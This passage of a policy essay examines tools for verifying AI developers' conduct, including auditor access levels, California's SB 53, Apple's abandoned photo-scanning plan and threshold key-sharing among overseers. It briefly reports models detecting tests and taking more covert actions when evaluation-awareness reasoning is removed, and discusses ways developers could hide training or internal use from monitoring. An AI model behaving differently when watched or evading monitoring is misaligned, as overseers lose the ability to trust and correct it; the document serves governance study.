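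Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity, use its internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, and fine-tune it to see whether suppressed abilities return. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests, which help an auditor decide where to look.

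An auditor may want to check whether a model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and report that none looked suspicious. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity records if the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can find that information, the auditor has much better evidence that the model isn't using it.

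*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage is now in doubt because recent models often detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 rose from 13.2% to 24.2% of cases when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being evaluated.

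That experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks for access to a model's unedited reasoning and internal activity, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to have any tool the developer uses internally to make a model less aware that it is being tested.

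Auditors can have deeper access to a model without receiving its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the model. This resembles an enclave test with far fewer restrictions on the program. Blocking downloads doesn't fully protect the weights, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some internal readings. But sharing a small part of the weights may do little harm. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having somebody adjudicate.

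White-box methods also do not prove that a model is safe. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that tools for interpreting models are imperfect and that thoroughly analyzing large ones is an unsolved problem. An accurate certificate would record which dangers auditors looked for, how hard they looked and what they found.

### Taking one rule apart

Many proposed rules combine several claims from the table. Suppose a developer may not use any model above a certain size internally until the model has passed a safety test. The limit could be 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. An overseer would have to establish that:

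1. the developer has declared every model above the limit;
2. it has added up the training operations correctly;
3. each of these models passed the agreed test on a known date;
4. nobody at the company used the model before that date.

A test result is the easiest fact to confirm. An enclave can link the score to a fingerprint of the weights, and a public log can establish the date.

Adding up the training compute takes more care because SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in its original run crosses the limit if reinforcement learning adds another 2 × 10²⁵. The overseer can check the total by rerunning samples of the training if the developer has kept honest records of each stage.

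Training a model of this size, which takes 10²⁶ operations, would be fairly hard to hide. If an H100 processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would take about 69 million GPU-hours. The hypothetical data center in the earlier accounting example had 1.3 million unexplained GPU-hours a month, so hiding the training there would take more than four years. A secret site with about 16,000 chips could finish in six months, but it would draw about 16 megawatts, and satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10. Newer chips and better training methods will make such training easier to hide.

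Verification is weakest for early use of a declared model. The weights are already on the company's machines, and running them takes very little hardware. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fits on 16 H100s. Running it for a month would take 11,520 GPU-hours, or 0.16% of that data center's capacity. Dean and Larsen expected even a strengthened audit of computing use to have an error of about 6%, which is far too large to reveal this use.

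The developer also has legitimate reasons to run the model before it passes, because testing requires it and reinforcement learning consists largely of letting the model attempt tasks. The rule needs to specify whether it counts as use when, for example, an engineer asks a half-trained model to fix a bug in its own training code.

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels of assurance. An audit at the third level, with years of access and good accounting of computing power, could detect undisclosed major training runs. Only the fourth level, with continuous monitoring and unannounced inspections, could detect relatively small hidden inference jobs. According to the paper, the fourth level was infeasible as of January 2026 but might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

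A developer could narrow the gap by encrypting the finished weights and giving the key to a broker that releases it only after the model passes its tests. But the training machines need readable weights, so somebody could copy them before the developer encrypts them. The best evidence about early use will probably come from people who work at the developer.

### Where people do better than cryptography

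A company gains most from using a model early if many of its employees use it, but then many people know about it. If 300 engineers use an untested model and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. With three engineers, it is about 3%. Employees influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

An overseer can also ask an engineer whether the company has another model, whether managers ignored a warning, or what people do when the official safeguard slows them down. An attestation would cover these subjects only if somebody had planned to measure them.

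Company documents help auditors detect selective reporting. If a developer runs 20 safety tests and submits the five best results, all five may have valid proofs. An auditor who reads the test logs, release checklists and records of decisions may notice the other 15. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects its second level of audit to catch such cherry-picking, as well as gaps between a company's written policy and its practice. Auditors at that level spend months repeating a sample of the company's tests and interviewing staff from several departments. The paper roughly estimates that such an audit costs $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for a lighter one that relies mostly on what the company says.

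These methods are weak against a determined conspiracy. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that the same second-level audit could miss long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud and "shadow" systems. Documents can be false, and employees can lie or be afraid to speak. But cryptography can make some of this evidence harder to fake. If a company makes a cryptographic commitment to its decision records every day, it can't rewrite them when an investigation begins, and an auditor can compare them with what employees remember.

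### What California's law asks for

SB 53 relies on documents and insiders. Its main duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight.

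The company sends summaries of its assessments of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. This is a basic form of structured transparency with very little verification. The statute itself gives no agency a new power to test a model or inspect the records behind a summary.

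It also doesn't contain the rule in the example. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define an adequate assessment, require particular tests or stop a company from releasing a model that fails its own. If a company promises in its framework to test models before internal use, breaking that promise can cost it up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this group. Without such a promise, using an untested model doesn't violate SB 53. An earlier draft went further on third-party assessments, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly, but under the final law companies only have to describe how they use them.

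The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices an untested model in the company's coding tool may not qualify. Older Californian law protects other employees who report violations, but that helps less if early use isn't a violation. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says the protected group is ambiguously defined.

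*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law as a first step. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check what the companies say, and the evidence informs later rules. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also count the level of detail in the frameworks among the main choices still to make.

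In the example, this approach would call for a framework that says exactly when internal use may begin, and an outside evaluator who checks that the model passed its test first. That would work well for verifying the test result, but incident reports would do little to reveal early use. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or some other serious harm, except when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could use an untested model for months without either happening.

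California has begun to set up outside checks. SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. But neither law requires developers to be audited, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Certification also doesn't determine who pays. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. It also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

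On 18 November, California published recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the proposals from January. Testing during development could catch a dangerous model before staff start to rely on it, but legislators would first have to decide which tests a model must pass and what counts as internal use.

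## Do these tools make strong oversight compatible with distributed power?

To find out whether any engineer had used an untested model, an overseer would have to watch every job on every machine, and probably the staff as well. Many rules meant to prevent a catastrophe raise the same difficulty. The overseer seems to need so much information and power to intervene that it becomes a danger itself. An agency that could look inside every data center could pass trade secrets to a favored company, or read what opposition politicians ask their chatbots.

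The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a future technology let any small group destroy a city, civilisation might survive only with extremely effective policing and global governance. As an illustration, he imagined everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and he acknowledged that such a system could enable tyranny.

Structured transparency weakens the tradeoff between strong oversight and distributed power but doesn't remove it. The tools can limit what an overseer learns, often very tightly, but they do much less to limit who decides what is forbidden or who enforces the decision.

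### Four hopeful views

Eric Drexler, who coined the term structured transparency, argues in *Security without Dystopia* that systems built on it could meet real security needs "without granting abusable powers". He sketches a system for detecting bomb plots or bioterrorism in which AI models search detailed data inside a secure boundary and report only specific threats. Human investigators may ask a limited number of questions about a case. Strong evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a subpoena does. Sensitive steps need keys from several parties, and overseers can withdraw permissions after an abuse.

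He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar limits on how often they could inspect each other's missile sites and what inspectors could see. He concedes that large systems will be complex, have more ways to fail, and have to satisfy demands for trust.

His limit on questions, which he calls a query budget, would work well against mass surveillance. If investigators could look up 1,000 people a month in a country of 50 million, they would need more than 4,000 years to look up everyone. But they could still look up every member of parliament and several hundred journalists in the first month.

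Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argues that over the past two centuries technology has given people more privacy from their families and neighbours but less from governments and companies. He blames institutions' growing knowledge about people partly on the bundling problem. If AI could do the work of the employees who now read people's data, and multiparty computation became efficient enough to run that AI, institutions could in principle serve people without learning anything about them. They would then find it harder to justify collecting more information. Garfinkel's optimism depends on large technical advances, and it mainly concerns institutions that collect data because they need it. Stopping a government that wants to abuse its power would still require other means.

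Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather reduce the need for oversight. His "defensive accelerationism", which he set out in 2023, favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. If a deliberately released virus could infect only a few people, governments would have less reason to watch everyone capable of making one. People would be safer without having to trust whoever is in charge. This approach works only where defence can keep up with attack, and Buterin later described an emergency brake on AI hardware in case milder measures weren't enough.

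Tang wants AI testing to be resistant to capture, open, private and secure, without trading one off against another. A developer would publish an identity hash with each version of its model and record the complete safety test in an enclave. It would also place an identical copy of the model in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models exceed it on every tracked risk. Anyone could then rerun the tests and check whether the original safety assessment was accurate, so no single agency would have the final say. Until then, however, whoever runs the escrow holds the weights, which brings back the recursive oversight problem unless several parties split the key. Someone also has to judge when public models have caught up.

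### Three separate powers

An overseer may have the power to know what people are doing, decide what is forbidden, and enforce that decision. Suppose a law requires AI companies to have a program in an enclave read every chat and report only users who ask for help making nerve agents. If ten million people use a service in a day and three ask for such help, the government learns about only those three.

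Then a new government adds "organising an illegal strike" to the list. The enclave still hides everyone else's chats, and its attestation correctly confirms that the new program is running. The cryptography works as well as before, but it doesn't affect whether the people reported get a warning letter or a prison sentence.

Attestation helps in one way, because anyone who checks it will notice if the program changes. If the law also requires the government to publish the program, voters and judges will know what changed, but they still need the power to reverse the change.

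### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple designed a system much like this for photographs. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. A security review by Apple (2021) explains how the matching was to work:

1. Child safety organisations compute a perceptual hash of each known abuse image. Unlike an ordinary hash, it is designed to stay the same when somebody resizes or crops the picture.
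2. Apple keeps only the hashes submitted by at least two organisations in countries with different governments. It encrypts this list and installs it on every phone as part of the operating system.
3. The phone compares each photo with the list during the upload. Encryption stops the phone from learning the result, which it attaches to the photo in a sealed "safety voucher".
4. Once an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches, Apple's servers can open the vouchers for the matching photos. All the others stay sealed.
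5. A second hash and then a human reviewer check low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If the reviewer confirms that they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organisation.

Below the threshold, Apple could not count an account's matches, because each phone mixed in dummy vouchers. In a trial on 100 million ordinary photos, the first hash produced three false matches. To be cautious, Apple assumed a higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of 30 false matches would be less than 1 in 10³². Photos in one library often resemble each other, so the errors would not be fully independent, but the margin is very large.

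Deliberate false matches were a bigger worry. Within 48 hours of the hash function's code being published, people had made images whose hashes matched those of unrelated pictures. Apple's second hash was a reasonable defence. The security blog Educated Guesswork explains that it ran only on servers and that Apple could replace it without changing anyone's phone.

The plan therefore limited Apple's knowledge very well, but its critics worried mainly about the other two powers. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), 14 security researchers, including some of the inventors of modern cryptography, argued that only policy kept the system from searching for other things. They warned that a government could order Apple to add pictures of protest leaders to the list, lower the threshold of 30, or scan photos that people never uploaded. They cited Green Dam, software that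 China required on new computers from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

Asked whether the system could detect anything else, Apple answered, "Our process is designed to prevent that from happening," according to MacRumors' *Apple Publishes FAQ to Address Concerns About CSAM Detection and Messages Scanning* (2021). Under the two-country rule, no single government could add a picture. Every user would get the same operating system, so Apple couldn't secretly give one person a different list. Apple would publish a fingerprint of the whole list for users to compare with the one on their phones, and auditors could confirm that the list contained only hashes that both organisations had submitted. If somebody still slipped in a political photo, a reviewer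 would see that it wasn't an abuse image and would not report the user. Apple also promised to refuse any government that asked for more.

Abelson and colleagues doubted that Apple could keep such a promise. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centers controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Governments could also work together. If Russia and Belarus both submitted the same list, Apple would have to accept it or change its definition of a separate jurisdiction.

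The audit could show where the hashes came from but not what the pictures were, because hardly anyone can legally look at them. An attacker could even alter a real abuse image so that its hash also matched a political photo, and the child safety organisations could then add that hash in good faith.

The human reviewers were Apple's best answer, because a hash secretly added to the list would not by itself get anyone reported. But the reviewers worked for Apple, and a government with enough leverage to change the list could probably change their instructions too.

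| Power | Who held it in Apple's plan | What limited it | What could remove the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which photos match | Apple, after 30 matches | Encryption | A software update |
| Deciding which photos are forbidden | Child safety organisations | Two countries had to agree; published fingerprint of the list | Collusion, or a new law |
| Enforcing | Apple's reviewers, then the police | Human review and Apple's promise | A government order |

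The digital rights group EFF delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures to Apple's executives. Apple postponed its photo-scanning plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It did not explain why until August 2023, in a letter to a child safety group, which is reprinted in full in Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. By then Apple shared its critics' concern about what others might do with the system, and it asked how users could be sure that such a tool "has not been reconfigured to surveil for other content", such as political activity. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) observes that this brought Apple's message into line with its resistance to back doors in encrypted messaging. Apple's letter also mentions data thieves and innocent people caught up in scans, but it names no flaw in the matching protocol.

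Giving up the plan also had a downside, since abuse images that the scan might have found can stay on iCloud. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a class action against Apple over such images. *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple* (Chawake, 2026) reports that a 1996 law shields the company from liability. The judge said it was up to lawmakers to protect children, according to *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). A separate suit by West Virginia will continue in that state's courts (Douglas, 2026, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*).

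### How far the comparison with AI goes

Apple's plan would have searched the photos of ordinary people whom nobody suspected of anything. Most tools for overseeing AI inspect a small number of companies, which have trade secrets but not private lives. The critics' argument against Apple's plan is therefore a weak argument against metering a data center's electricity, but it applies fully to scanning users' chats, even inside an enclave.

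AI oversight also has the same problem with secret lists that Apple had. An overseer has to hide its test questions and the exact triggers of a misuse filter from the people it is trying to catch, so outsiders can't tell whether somebody has added to either list.

Abelson and colleagues also point out that high costs limit surveillance by forcing the police to choose their targets. An average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so tapping a million people would have cost $119 billion. A scan that costs almost nothing removes that limit, and it is easier to defend politically if it reveals almost nothing about innocent people. The same is true of any cheap and discreet check, so the law has to limit its use when budgets no longer do.

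### Who owns the machinery

The legal scholar Michael Veale and the computer scientist Seda Gürses argue that whoever controls computing infrastructure has power over others even without seeing their data. Veale's example in 2020 was exposure notification, the Apple and Google system whose private statistics were discussed earlier. The phones revealed very little to anyone, but the two companies decided which health apps could use Bluetooth in the background. They supported only apps that kept contact records on the phones. France wanted a central database and asked Apple to relax its restrictions, without success. Britain built a centralised app and then abandoned it. The companies' design was better for privacy, but it also let them overrule elected governments on a public health question.

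The owner of an enclave could have similar power over AI testing. It could raise its prices, turn away an evaluator it dislikes, or delay a test until after a product launch. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that Google was still part of the trust chain in the double-blind test of Gemini.

This objection is correct, but it is a reason to change who owns the machines, which overseers can do with ordinary contracts and laws. A regulator could buy its own servers, require open standards so that a test can move to another host within days, and forbid hosts from refusing evaluators. Handing the overseer all the data would not solve the problem, because the data would still have to be stored on somebody's computers.

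Chips are harder to diversify. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, so the governments that regulate those companies can deny chips to everyone else. They have this power with or without verification tools, and the United States already uses it through export controls. With good verification of how buyers use their chips, a government might allow sales under conditions instead of banning sales to a whole country. But if the chips also contain a remote off switch, the supplier keeps its power long after the sale. Recording where chips are is much less dangerous in this respect than being able to disable them.

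Compliance costs could concentrate power among large developers. A thorough audit, at an estimated $1 million, would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 10% for a start-up that earns $10 million. California's law avoids most of this problem by reserving its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governments could also pay for shared test software, so that each small developer doesn't have to build its own. Exemptions work only as long as small companies can't train dangerous models, and more of them will be able to as training gets cheaper.

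Large developers may also shape the rules. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies and modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The companies have the money and expertise, but a body that depends on them for its budget may hesitate to fail their models and may write rules that suit their existing systems better than a newcomer's. A compulsory levy would reduce the first risk, and seats for smaller developers and outside researchers would reduce the second.

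### A 3-of-5 rule

If no overseer can be trusted with the remaining powers, several can share them. The mathematics behind Apple's 30-match threshold also works for people. Suppose the key to a data center's sealed records is the number 5. A dealer hides it in the formula 5 + 2*x* + *x*² and gives each of five members the result for a different value of *x*:

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
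| Share | 8 | 13 | 20 | 29 | 40 |

Any three members can work out the formula, and with it the key. For example, members 1, 2 and 3 can calculate the key as 3 × 8 − 3 × 13 + 20 = 5. Two members can't, because every possible starting number has a curve of this kind that passes through their two points. Real systems pick the numbers at random and wrap the arithmetic around, as in the payroll example. They also usually have the members produce a joint signature without assembling the key, since anyone who saw the whole key could keep a copy.

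When *k* of *n* members must agree to a request, any *k* of them can approve it, so any *k* can also abuse the power. Any *n* − *k* + 1 members can block a request, because fewer than *k* remain to approve it.

| Members who must agree | Fewest who can abuse the power | Fewest who can block its use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

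Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single overseer. Requiring all five cuts the chance of abuse to 0.001%, but then one corrupt member can protect a cheating developer, and the chance of having at least one is 41%.

Members are rarely independent, though. Say that two rival states, A and B, appoint two members each and a neutral body appoints the fifth:

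| Who agrees | Keys | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A alone | 2 | Fails | Fails |
| State A and the neutral member | 3 | Passes | Fails |
| State B and the neutral member | 3 | Passes | Fails |
| States A and B | 4 | Passes | Passes |

Under the 3-of-5 rule, any two of the three parties can approve a request, so the neutral member has as much influence as a state with two keys. A state that secretly controlled that member could open its rival's records whenever it liked, which makes the neutral seat a natural target for an operation like Crypto AG. Under the 4-of-5 rule, both states must approve every request, so the neutral key no longer matters and each state can veto any inspection, including of itself. The rivals might agree to routine inspections in advance and vote only on more intrusive ones. A state could then refuse an intrusive inspection, but it could not stop the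 routine ones without openly breaking the agreement.

In a domestic system, the five keys might go to a safety institute, a court, a privacy regulator, a parliamentary committee and an independent laboratory. A government that gradually appointed its allies to three of these bodies would control the system without breaking any encryption. Long, staggered terms would slow this process, and reserving a key for the opposition would make full control harder.

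The rule must also cover software updates. French and Dutch police intercepted messages on EncroChat, a phone network popular with drug dealers, by taking over its update server and sending out a doctored version of the app. Similarly, anyone who can change the program that checks the five signatures can bypass the signature requirement.

Buterin's emergency brake applies a similar rule to enforcement. Large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed a permission every week. Any one of them could stop the chips by withholding its signature, which gives each a great deal of power. The design limits that power by using the same permission for every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips and leave an ally's running. That makes sense for a worldwide emergency, but it wouldn't work against a single company that broke the rules.

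### Limits on the overseer

Public rules would help people notice when an overseer takes on new powers. In the United States, though, Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of hacking ability to define "covered frontier models", according to Tech Policy Press. Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models to do badly on a published test. But the government could also change the test to catch a company it disliked without outsiders knowing. It could publish a cryptographic commitment to each version, so that outsiders could tell when the test changed, and let judges or legislators with security clearance examine any change. The definition of a covered model and the consequences of being one could still be public.

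A narrow scope is easiest to enforce when the equipment can't exceed it. Abelson and colleagues give the examples of speed cameras that detect only speeding at one location and telephone systems that support only a limited number of wiretaps. Some safeguards in Baker and colleagues' verification scheme work this way. For example, a power sensor is too coarse to reveal a developer's code, whoever controls it. Other safeguards, such as an agreed list of interview topics, depend on inspectors keeping to the rules. If a sensor that can collect only limited data is enough for the job, an overseer should prefer it to a powerful one restricted by software.

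Expiry dates make it easier to end a power that people no longer want. Under the 3-of-5 rule, a permanent monitoring order stays in force until three members vote to end it. If the order instead lapses after a year, three members must vote to renew it, so absences make it more likely to end. The European Union's 2006 directive on data retention, which made telephone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications, had no expiry date and stayed in force until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2014. In AI oversight, however, a developer could wait for a short-lived power to expire. Routine inspections should therefore continue by default, and short expiry dates should apply to emergency powers and unusually deep searches.

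The overseer needs to leave records too. It could commit to a log of every query, and the developer could see the entries after a delay long enough to protect an investigation. Abelson and colleagues take a similar principle from a 2019 Carnegie Endowment study, that people should eventually find out if the police have searched their phones. The overseer should also publish figures on what its checks achieve, because without them nobody can judge whether a monitoring power is worth keeping. In 2020 Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases of child abuse material, but Abelson and colleagues found no proper statistics on how many led to investigations or convictions.

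Finally, the checks should apply to the overseer's own government. If inspectors examine every company but a ministry can train models in secret, the rules will concentrate power in that ministry. The government could let the same five-member body test its military models in a secure room and publish only whether they passed. The government will be reluctant to agree, and a domestic regulator can't force it to. But a parliament could make these tests a condition of funding the programme, and a rival state could make them a condition of accepting inspections itself.
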